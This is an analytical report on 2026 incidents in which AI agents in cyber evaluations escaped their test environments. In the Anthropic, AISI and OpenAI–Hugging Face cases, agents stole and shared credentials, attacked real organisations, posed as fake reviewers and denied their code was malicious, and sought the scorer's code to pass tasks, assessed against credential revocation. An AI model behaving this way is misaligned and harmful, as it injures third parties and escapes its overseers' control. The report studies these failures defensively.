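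According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI planted no route through this network because it wanted to see whether models could find one themselves. The agents started without any credentials for the company's Windows network. To win, they had to recover the stored, scrambled password of the research section's built-in administrator account, so every successful agent ended up holding someone else's credential.

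| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but it might not always succeed. A model that solved the range 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score over 12 runs (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably above 78%. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is less certain because it leaves out runs that didn't finish.

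Several features of the test made it easier. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security staff, and its software lacked the latest updates. A mistake in the router's settings let the agents reach protected services without first compromising the outer machines. AISI also had to switch off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation. Credential Guard might have made some steps harder, which matters because the goal was to extract a stored credential.

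In other respects a real company might be an easier target. Zero Energy had no real users and none of the old systems that companies accumulate, so it probably had fewer forgotten keys than the workplaces that GitGuardian scanned. The agents had to do original security research to get in, which wouldn't be necessary for an agent that found an administrator's working password in a chat message.

Zero Energy also had no cloud identity provider where a company could cancel accounts. At the median pace, a company that noticed the intrusion early would have had hours to start revoking credentials, far longer than PocketOS had. But the range had nobody to revoke them, so the result doesn't show whether revocation would have stopped the agents.

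Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra too, and its results are more mixed. Its FrontierCyber suite sets security objectives on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model's success rates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
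| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. Still, a model that beat Zero Energy in every finished run failed most of Irregular's hard challenges, so it can't get into everything. These overall success rates don't separate break-ins that relied on stolen credentials from those that relied on software flaws.

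### Anthropic's four incidents

In 2026, several cyber ranges and capture-the-flag exercises failed to keep agents away from real companies, as they were designed to do. These accidents are some of the best evidence of what agents do with credentials that belong to someone else.

After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. On 30 July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic found a fourth in August.

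All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open. The models ran without the filters that normally block hacking, although they had been through their usual safety training. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs it had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took credentials for the company's applications and infrastructure and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In September Anthropic added that the model had deleted records. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the systems were real but continued.

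Claude Mythos 5 published three versions of a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library for the programming language Python. It needed an email address to register an account, and looked for a phone number to set one up. It tried to use credentials for online payment services and to find cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When that failed, it found a free email service and used that to register.

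The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems ran it. One of these belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent back that company's credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into one of the company's databases. The model had no information about the company when it published the package. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular could have listed those credentials in advance as ones the agent might find.

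An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, couldn't reach its fictional target either. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application, partly with credentials the company had left on a public page. It later noticed that the application's cloud account had no connection to the exercise, concluded that this target was real, and stopped.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it couldn't abort its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others but doesn't consider it more severe. The July review missed it because the agent Anthropic used to search for runs with internet access overlooked some of them. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

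The three incidents in the first review involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six came from a single exercise in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company, so the rate among agents in that situation must be much higher than the average.

The earliest of the three incidents in the first review dated from April, and Anthropic contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it reached hadn't detected anything, so until then they had no particular reason to cancel the credentials Claude had taken.

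### Anthropic's revised explanation

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models there was no internet access, so they assumed everything they found was part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped without being prompted.

Anthropic withdrew much of this in its September assessment. It now puts much of the blame on biased reasoning, because the models had good evidence that they were on the real internet.

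The clearest example is Mythos 5, which wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then reasoned its way to the false conclusion that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, without the rest of the run, those copies were much more likely to identify the system as real.

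Mythos 5 also wrote several times that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real. In follow-up questioning, it acknowledged possible harm more readily when Anthropic said that no outside observer would see the answer. This looks more like indifference to whether the harm was real than an honest mistake, although Anthropic treats what a model writes about itself as imperfect evidence.

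The research model stopped on its own in the original run, but when Anthropic reran it from points in that transcript, it kept attacking in most of the new runs. Anthropic now says the original outcome may have been lucky. An operator who saw only the original run might have concluded that the model could be trusted to recognise a stranger's system and leave it alone.

Most of the public evidence about these incidents comes from Anthropic, which had to correct its first account within weeks. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a study of how to contain agents during security tests, treats developers' incident reports as preliminary for reasons like this. Anthropic has signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The agreement, which runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended, gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period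 of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information.

### The same fault at other developers

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that a similar accident to Anthropic's had happened with one of its models during an Irregular exercise. The fictional target's name matched a real website's address, and the model broke into the website. According to Irregular's investigation, the model then found and used credentials for running the site. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a Meta model also compromised an outside organisation while Irregular was testing it.

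CyberScoop quotes Irregular as saying that only "a few interactions" with its test environments had led to real attacks. These cases share a cause, so they shouldn't count as independent discoveries about how agents behave. They do show that the behaviour isn't limited to one company's models.

Anthropic says Claude broke in using only basic techniques and exploited no complex vulnerabilities, and OpenAI describes its model's case similarly. The companies these agents attacked were not hard to get into, so the lack of an internet connection was mainly what had kept such agents away from strangers' credentials in other tests.

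### AISI's July incident

AISI's accident was different because the internet access was intentional. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven models 122 times in all, with their cyber filters disabled, and let them use the internet to download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

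Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The other five models had only about nine runs each, so the last row doesn't show that they are safe. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would still have about a 12% chance of completing nine runs without an incident (0.79⁹ ≈ 0.12). The runs also weren't independent, since some agents picked up what earlier ones had left behind.

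Most of the unauthorised actions were part of one sustained effort by Mythos 5 to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, which it had found on GitHub and apparently mistaken for part of the exercise. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram of the attempt from AISI's technical report. The agent opened a GitHub account to submit the code and emailed the project's two maintainers under invented names. When somebody warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. It then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong, and thanked that account for its help.

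A maintainer refused the code. A suspicious member of the public had tested it, but in an isolated environment, to which the agent briefly gained access. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, although it says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. Its security staff learned of the activity only when general monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. The timeline in AISI's diagram runs to 34.5 hours.

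AISI attributes the behaviour partly to the difficulty of the task and partly to a faulty prompt, which in some runs led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task's scope. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents did the same in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

The wording of the task didn't prevent it either. In July Anthropic had suggested that its own incidents probably wouldn't have happened if the prompts had said which systems were in scope. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems they could not, but it didn't explain what they were allowed to do on the internet. An operator who gives an agent internet access should therefore set rules for what the agent may do online as well as list the permitted targets.

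### Accounts that agents opened themselves

Agents also registered their own accounts in the PyPI and AISI incidents. Mythos 5 opened accounts with an email provider, PyPI and GitHub, and GPT-5.6 Sol registered with outside networking services.

Such accounts can outlast the agent. In AISI's tests, later agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The earlier agent had also posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge.

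GPT-5.6 Sol found and used a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public view. That agent was presumably Mythos 5, since AISI attributes all the other unauthorised actions to it. If the token came from an account the other agent had registered, it had never belonged to a person or company that might notice it was missing.

AISI could stop the runs itself, but it needed GitHub's help to deal with what the agents had left on its platform. According to the law firm Lowenstein, GitHub suspended the account an agent had created and worked with AISI to remove the remaining material and notify affected users.

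If an operator keeps full transcripts of its agents' work, it may be able to recover the login details for accounts like these and close the accounts itself. But it first has to know that they exist, and an agent working for 34 hours can open many.

### What transfers to ordinary use

A model that can find and use credentials during an exercise can presumably do so while fixing a bug, but it is harder to judge from the exercise whether it would.

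Anthropic believes the worst behaviour in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside its tests. The instruction to attack matters because a capture-the-flag exercise invites an agent to use any password it finds, while a request to update a website doesn't. But Opus 4.6 took a colleague's GitHub token during ordinary work at Anthropic, so agents can use someone else's credentials without being told to attack. The exercises are better evidence of how far an agent may go once it starts using such credentials than of how often it will start.

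The missing safeguards are another difference. Anthropic tested the protections on its public products against its three main incidents. The cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and Claude Code's filter for dangerous actions would have blocked two. The company's new live monitors also caught this behaviour reliably.

These results are encouraging, but Anthropic was testing its own safeguards on incidents it already knew about. Filters like these also have more to detect when an agent writes malicious software than when it uses a key it found, as the agent at PocketOS did.

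Newer models may not behave better in every respect. In Anthropic's simulated replication, its later models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5. But in September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The incidents are most directly relevant to revocation because of the kinds of credentials involved:

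| Agent | What it obtained | Who could cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A company's application and infrastructure credentials | That company |
| Mythos 5, in Anthropic's test | A security company's credentials | The security company |
| Mythos 5, in Anthropic's test | Email and PyPI accounts | The email provider and PyPI, or anyone with the login |
| Anthropic's research model | Credentials from a publicly visible page | The company that exposed them |
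| OpenAI's model, in Irregular's test | Credentials for running a website | The website's owner |
| Mythos 5, in AISI's test | GitHub accounts | GitHub, or anyone with the login |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in AISI's test | Another agent's GitHub token | GitHub, or anyone with the login |

None of these was a given credential, so revoking the agents' identities would have left everything in the table working.

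Stopping the agents would have worked better, but the people running the tests first had to notice that something was wrong. AISI noticed within days. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, long after the run had ended. By then, the useful response was to tell the affected companies which credentials the agent had taken so they could cancel them.

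## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test of revocation

Anthropic discovered its four incidents too late to contain the agents, and AISI stopped its agents outright. OpenAI cancelled its agents' credentials during an incident, on 5 July 2026, and then resumed testing. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July. Over the next five days they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

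OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have all published accounts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers about 1,300 agent transcripts, which the investigators examined over six days at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI didn't pay METR or Redwood for the work, but it chose the dates the investigators examined and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, although that model had taken part in the intrusion, and they caught it making errors.

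### One credential for many agents

The agents were working on the security tasks in ExploitGym. They ran in isolated containers that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet. They got code packages from Artifactory, JFrog software that OpenAI ran as a package service inside its research network.

Many of the agents' runs shared one Artifactory credential that they had been given. Cancelling it would therefore cut off all those runs at once, and a request made with it didn't show which agent had sent it.

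OpenAI traces the problem back to May, when agents used this credential to leave files for one another in Artifactory. The credential already allowed this, so they didn't have to exploit a flaw, and they came to use the files as an improvised message board. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated run found six exposed Hugging Face user tokens and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion, but the agents behaved in much the same way.

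On 26 June, at 20:15 UTC, agents exploited a flaw in how Artifactory renewed tokens to turn the shared credential into an administrator token. Within 22 minutes they had used that token to create two administrator accounts. They then installed plugins that let them run commands inside the service. If OpenAI had revoked only the shared credential at this point, both accounts and the plugins would have stayed in place.

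A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI acted after the agents' heavy use made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised account and the plugins, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By then the agents had held administrator access for nine days.

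### The return to the internet

OpenAI brought a rebuilt Artifactory online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the flawed method of renewing tokens.

These measures worked as OpenAI intended. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed later that day, and on 9 July agents tried and failed to become administrators again. They didn't regain administrator access until 13 July, when they found a different flaw.

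But the agents could get online without the old credential or administrator access. OpenAI allowed cyber evaluations to resume on 7 July, and the first runs that Wijk and colleagues examined started at about 21:00 UTC. About three hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached a public bug-tracking site. Agents later exploited flaws in Artifactory that OpenAI hadn't known about.

The rebuilt service also answered some requests from callers that presented no credential. On 9 July it gave agents tokens that were valid for a year and belonged to no named user. OpenAI couldn't have stopped this by revoking an agent's identity, because these requests didn't require one.

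The agents that got online were new copies, not running agents that had carried on after losing their credentials. But revocation did not remove what the model had already learned. According to OpenAI, the research model behind most of the activity had trained during the weeks when agents could use the first message board and reach the internet through Artifactory. The rebuild wiped that board, but by the evening of 8 July agents had made new ones. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there.

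OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 of them had used the main board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face by then. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why agents wanted Hugging Face's data

Most of the agents that looked for ways around their sandbox had tasks they couldn't solve. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into using the flaw the agent is supposed to exploit. Agents given those targets looked for another way to pass.

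Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden string that counted as the answer. They didn't submit it because they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They hoped to find the scorer's code, or records of other runs, on Hugging Face. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have passed without attacking anybody.

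Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting the scorer's code, information about it or access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
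| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, so small differences mean little. But two thirds of the agents apparently wanted infrastructure or credentials that many agents could use, beyond what their own tasks required. This makes revocation harder, because an agent may collect credentials long before it tries to use them.

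Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but they rarely held back. One agent avoided the attack altogether. Another kept using stolen Hugging Face credentials but decided not to restart or delete the company's machines. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human about the misconduct, and no agent did so. One agent that saw exposed credentials decided that reporting them wasn't its task. A warning at that point might have given the owners time to revoke the credentials.

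### Found keys on the message board

At about 08:00 UTC on 9 July, the agent that had started the main board asked whether anyone had credentials for Hugging Face, because it wanted a restricted dataset there. Other agents began looking for credentials.

That evening agents found a stranger's login for an outside file-storage service in a public archive of pasted text. OpenAI calls the service only "Organization 1". The agents were using the account 45 minutes later, and for the next four days they stored data, credentials and attack code there. They had also used an application that required no login to break into a sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The sandbox gave them a more flexible internet connection. The break-in did not affect Modal's own platform.

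At 09:41 on 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset hosted on the site. It confirmed that the accounts had write access to the site, then posted the tokens to the board. Wijk and colleagues counted only two working credentials, but they hadn't seen OpenAI's report when they published, and OpenAI had wider access to its own records, so 14 is probably the better figure. Even two working tokens were enough to give agents accounts they hadn't registered.

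Containing agents one at a time works less well when they share credentials. Once a key is on the board, every other agent that reads the board can still use it, even if the agent that found it has its identity revoked or is shut down. One GPT-5.6 agent took a Hugging Face production credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. In another run, an agent tested a posted credential, extracted another pair of cloud-storage keys and posted which storage they opened.

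Revoking a shared key works no matter how widely agents have copied it. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes the discovery in September that agents had left Hugging Face keys in public web links. The copies had been online for more than two months, but Hugging Face confirmed that it had revoked the keys in July.

### Inside Hugging Face

Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw in how Hugging Face's servers processed datasets. At 04:38, a server returned private settings that included production credentials. Those credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later.

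The discovery drew in most of the other agents, raising the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack from about 20% to over 90%. At 16:07 an agent exploited a second flaw to run its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and from there agents began collecting credentials. By 21:06 they held a key to the company's code repositories, a token for its messaging platform and a key to its *VPN*, the private network that protected its internal systems. In less than 13 hours they went from running commands on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

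On 12 July agents used signing material taken from Hugging Face to forge a token, and downloaded a 731 MB private file from a user's account with it. They also obtained production database credentials and dozens of API keys for other companies' services. That night they used the stolen VPN key to connect the Modal customer's sandbox to Hugging Face's private network. Hugging Face had limited which machines could reach its code, but this connection got the sandbox past that restriction, and the agents downloaded four private repositories.

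Some limits on the intrusion held. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained temporary credentials for a single machine, but the cluster denied its requests for wider information and stored secrets. On 13 July another agent proposed a change to a private code repository, but nobody merged it. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or apps.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* reconstructs 17,613 actions by the agents. Most of these actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). A rejected key would be a small setback in such a campaign, because the agents kept working through frequent failures and had many other routes to try.

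### How Hugging Face cut off access

On 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, the company closed the flaws in its dataset processing and rebuilt the compromised machines, as well as revoking and replacing the affected credentials. Wijk and colleagues report that Hugging Face also contacted Modal about the compromised sandbox.

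Hugging Face had to learn which credentials the agents had touched before it could decide which to cancel. It used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The first models it tried, from commercial providers, refused the work because the logs were full of attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

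The transcripts show agents discovering that their stolen keys had stopped working. One agent thought about making a new token but no longer had access to the system it needed, so it waited. Another got an error from a service, guessed that the service was overloaded and also waited. A third posted on the message board that a Hugging Face token was now invalid, which saved other agents from trying it. These few examples come from agents that were still running late in the attack, when most of the coordinators had gone, but they suggest that agents treated revocation as a technical problem and not as a sign that they should stop.

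### The signing key left behind

While Hugging Face was shutting agents out, others returned to OpenAI's own package service. At 08:46 on 13 July they exploited another flaw in Artifactory, stole the key it used to sign tokens and created an administrator token for themselves. Half an hour later they were using that token to list the service's users and permissions.

OpenAI didn't notice for six days. The agents had left the stolen key, and code for forging tokens with it, in a part of Artifactory that anyone using the service could read without logging in. On 19 July, agents running a different research model found them during a separate evaluation. These agents created a new administrator token, and Artifactory accepted it.

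Revoking the credentials of every agent involved in the theft would have made no difference, because the agents that used the key on 19 July didn't need the first group's accounts or tokens. OpenAI points out that agents able to generate new administrator credentials don't have to maintain a hidden foothold.

The agents used this access to take control of the machine running Artifactory, steal more tokens and read 956 secrets from the system where OpenAI stored its keys. Some of the secrets were credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

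That tool had raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. Early on 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

The same day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from the outside storage account and asked Hugging Face to help revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigation had also found the storage account and the address of OpenAI's package service. Until then, Hugging Face hadn't known whose agents had attacked it, and OpenAI hadn't connected its agents to the attack.

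### The credentials and who could cancel them

The table lists the main credentials in the order agents used or obtained them. Where the accounts give no date for a credential, the table gives the nearest date on which access to it probably ended.

| Credential | Kind | Owner | Who could revoke it | When | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Artifactory credential | Given | OpenAI | OpenAI | 5–6 July | Agents got back online on 8 July without it |
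| Administrator token and accounts from 26 June | Minted through a flaw | OpenAI | OpenAI | 5 July, when it took the service offline | Attempts to become administrator again failed on 9 July |
| One-year Artifactory tokens from 9 July | Issued to callers with no identity | OpenAI | OpenAI | 20 July, when it blocked agents' access to the service | Agents couldn't turn them into administrator access |
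| Login for the outside storage account, found by 9 July | Found | A user of the service | That user or the service | No date published | Agents stored data and attack code there until 13 July |
| 14 Hugging Face user tokens, found on 10 July | Found | Hugging Face users | The users or Hugging Face | Probably 13–16 July | Agents gained accounts that could write to the site |
| Hugging Face production credentials, taken on 11–12 July | Found | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, or the outside service that issued the key | 13–16 July for those it identified | Agents reached internal data and code before the lockout |
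| Token forged with Hugging Face's signing material on 12 July | Minted | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by replacing the signing material | Probably 13–16 July | Agents downloaded a private 731 MB file |
| Artifactory signing key, stolen on 13 July, and tokens made with it | Found key, minted tokens | OpenAI | OpenAI, by replacing the key | Not before 19 July | Agents from another model became administrators |

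Only the top row contains a credential that OpenAI had issued to the agents. OpenAI could cancel four of the eight entries itself, but for days it did not know that agents had obtained three of those four.

### What ended the activity

The attack on Hugging Face was slowing before the company locked anyone out. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 reconstructed actions on 11 July (about 320 an hour), 3,892 on 12 July (about 160 an hour) and 1,130 on 13 July. The last action on 13 July was at 14:14, according to the company's timeline as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, so the rate that day was about 80 an hour.

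The main reason was probably that many of the agents had stopped running. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, because agents using up their individual budgets would be unlikely to stop together. Nothing suggests that anyone killed them in response to the attack.

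Agents may also have lost interest. They had come for information about the scorer, and Hugging Face's systems offered little. One leading agent had hoped these systems were connected to the ExploitGym targets and turned to other work when agents found no connection.

The lockout still mattered because the remaining agents were doing serious damage, including downloading the private code almost a full day after the coordinators had gone. Hugging Face ended their access by cancelling credentials and closing flaws together. Agents might have used any flaws left open to collect the replacement credentials, and they could have kept using the keys they already had if those had not been cancelled.

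OpenAI ended the activity by halting the evaluation. Responders stopped the active runs on 19 July, and by the next day they had blocked ExploitGym from starting again and cut agents off from Artifactory. OpenAI then shut down the research models.

### How fair a test it was

The case is strong evidence against relying on identity-based revocation alone. On 5 July OpenAI revoked the credentials it had issued to its agents and fixed the flaw that had made those credentials dangerous. New agents with the same behavioral tendencies were online within hours of the restart.

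The intrusion is weaker evidence against the system that supporters of revocation recommend, because OpenAI's agents shared a credential instead of each having its own. Separate identities would have helped responders work out which agents were behind the activity in June, and perhaps led them to stop the run. But they probably wouldn't have prevented the break-in, since the flaw in token renewal could have affected an individual credential too.

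Supporters could also say that the 14 Hugging Face tokens would have been useless to the agents if Hugging Face had issued bound tokens instead of bearer tokens. That is a good argument for bound tokens, but OpenAI did not control which kind Hugging Face issued. The agents might also have found another way in, since some were already trying to register their own accounts.

The agents also exploited software flaws, not just keys they had found. They got back online through flaws in Artifactory. They needed an account to upload a dataset to Hugging Face, but one flaw exposed the server's production credentials and another let them run commands. They also used a flaw to steal OpenAI's signing key. Even if every exposed key on the public internet had stopped working on 7 July, the agents could still have escaped from OpenAI's network.

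The keys that agents found did the most to help them spread inside Hugging Face, and revoking those keys faster could have achieved the most. Agents had the 14 user tokens for almost 19 hours before the first successful attack on a Hugging Face server. They had the VPN key for more than 26 hours before they used it to join the private network. They had OpenAI's signing key for six days before a different model picked it up. In each case the owner had time to cancel the credential but didn't yet know that an agent had it.

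## How quickly a found key can be revoked, and by whom

Supporters of revocation can reasonably reply to the Hugging Face case that the owner of a found key can cancel it, just as an operator can cancel a key it gave its agent. If owners did this quickly, an agent whose own identity was revoked would soon lose its found keys too.

To revoke a found key, somebody first has to notice that it is exposed and tell the owner. The owner then has to decide to replace it, and the cancellation has to reach every service that accepts the key. The agent can use the key until then. In July, OpenAI's agents were using a stranger's storage account 45 minutes after they found the login.

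### How soon strangers try a leaked key

Researchers can measure how soon somebody uses an exposed key by planting decoy keys, which look real and raise an alarm when used. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes an experiment with 75 throwaway GitHub repositories, each containing a live AWS key. Codatus made each repository public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. The earliest use came after six minutes. Most first uses came at around eight minutes, according to the experiment's author, who posts as peternovakdev.

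Keys on other sites attract less attention than keys on GitHub. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* describes a test with decoy AWS keys in public repositories on three sites. Strangers used the GitHub key 43 times in an hour and the GitLab key twice. Nobody used the Bitbucket key for 48 hours. The comparison is rough because the test had only one repository per site.

Many of these uses were probably harmless, because security companies also test whether keys work, and their requests look much like a thief's. When a writer for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, posted decoy keys on GitHub, alerts arrived within minutes, but almost all of the attempts to use the keys came from one company. The experiments show how soon strangers can get hold of a key, but not how soon someone does damage with it. An agent that finds a key while stuck on a task already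 has a reason to use it and may do so immediately.

### Six months of exposure at CISA

A leak at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks, shows how long a key's owner can take to revoke it. On 13 November 2025 a CISA contractor created a public GitHub repository called "Private-CISA" and began storing the agency's credentials there. They included administrator keys for three accounts on Amazon's cloud service for government, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026). GitHub normally blocks users from publishing secrets, but the contractor had turned that protection off.

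GitGuardian's scanners had sent the contractor nine automatic warnings by 13 May 2026. According to GitGuardian's *How we got a CISA GitHub leak taken down in 26 hours* (2026), its researchers examined the repository on 14 May, reported it through an official portal and received only an automatic acknowledgement. The next day they asked the journalist Brian Krebs for help, then reached CISA directly, and the repository went offline that evening.

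CISA's leaked Amazon keys remained valid for 48 hours after the repository containing them went offline. In *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported*, Dylan Ayrey, the founder of Truffle Security, describes testing a leaked private key that could change the settings of every repository in one of CISA's GitHub organisations. The key worked on 20 May, five days after the leaked repository went offline, and had stopped working by 21 May. On 22 May KrebsOnSecurity reported that CISA still hadn't replaced leaked credentials for several other important security products.

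CISA later explained that rotation took longer than it had expected because its systems were complex and connected to those of federal and industry partners. It also had no plan for responding to a leak on GitHub and had to write one during the incident. Ayrey counts at least ten different rotation procedures, involving six or more vendors.

CISA concluded from its logs that nobody had used the leaked credentials outside its own environments. But Ayrey and another researcher had both logged in with leaked keys to check that they worked, so CISA may have meant that nobody had misused them.

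| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From exposure to a stranger's first use | About 6 to 8 minutes on GitHub, in Codatus's experiment |
| From exposure to reaching someone at the agency who could act | Up to six months at CISA |
| From reaching the agency to taking the files offline | Less than a day at CISA |
| From taking the files offline to cancelling the keys | 48 hours for the Amazon keys, five to six days for the GitHub key and at least a week for some others |
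| From cancelling a key to the end of all access obtained with it | Depends on the service; up to an hour for access tokens that follow NIST's draft advice |

CISA acted quickly once GitGuardian reached the right people, and eventually replaced every credential in the environments the contractor administered. For most of the six months, no one at the agency knew about the leak.

### How many leaked keys survive

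Many owners leave their leaked keys active for years. GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that it had confirmed were valid in 2022, and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026.

If the figures were exactly 70% and 64%, then 64 ÷ 70, or about 91.4%, of the keys that worked at the start of 2025 still worked at the end of the year, a decline of about 8.6%. At that yearly rate, it would take nearly eight years for half of the remaining keys to stop working.

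This projection assumes that each surviving key has the same chance of being revoked every year. It also counts every key that fails the test as revoked, although some may have failed because a company closed its account or a service shut down. GitGuardian reports "nearly" 70% and "over" 64%, so the true decline was probably slightly smaller than 8.6%.

The share of keys that stop working each year seems to fall as the keys get older. About 30% of the 2022 keys had stopped working by January 2025, when they had been exposed for two to three years. That is 11% to 16% a year, a faster rate than in the following year. GitGuardian reports that 23% of the valid secrets it found in 2025 had stopped working by the retest in January 2026. An owner who doesn't cancel a key in the first year may well leave it working for several more.

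Revocation may be getting slightly more common. In January 2026, 66% of the secrets from 2023 still worked, compared with nearly 70% of the secrets from 2022 at the same age.

Other studies have followed keys over shorter periods:

| Keys | Time since the leak or the warning | Share still working |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 keys leaked on GitHub in autumn 2023 (Truffle Security) | 31 days after the leak | 74% |
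| 1,175 keys on websites (Demir and colleagues) | 14 days after researchers began warning owners | 74% |
| The same 1,175 keys | 172 days after researchers began warning owners | 56% |
| Over 22,000 keys on GitLab and Bitbucket (Truffle Security) | About six months after the first scan | 81% |

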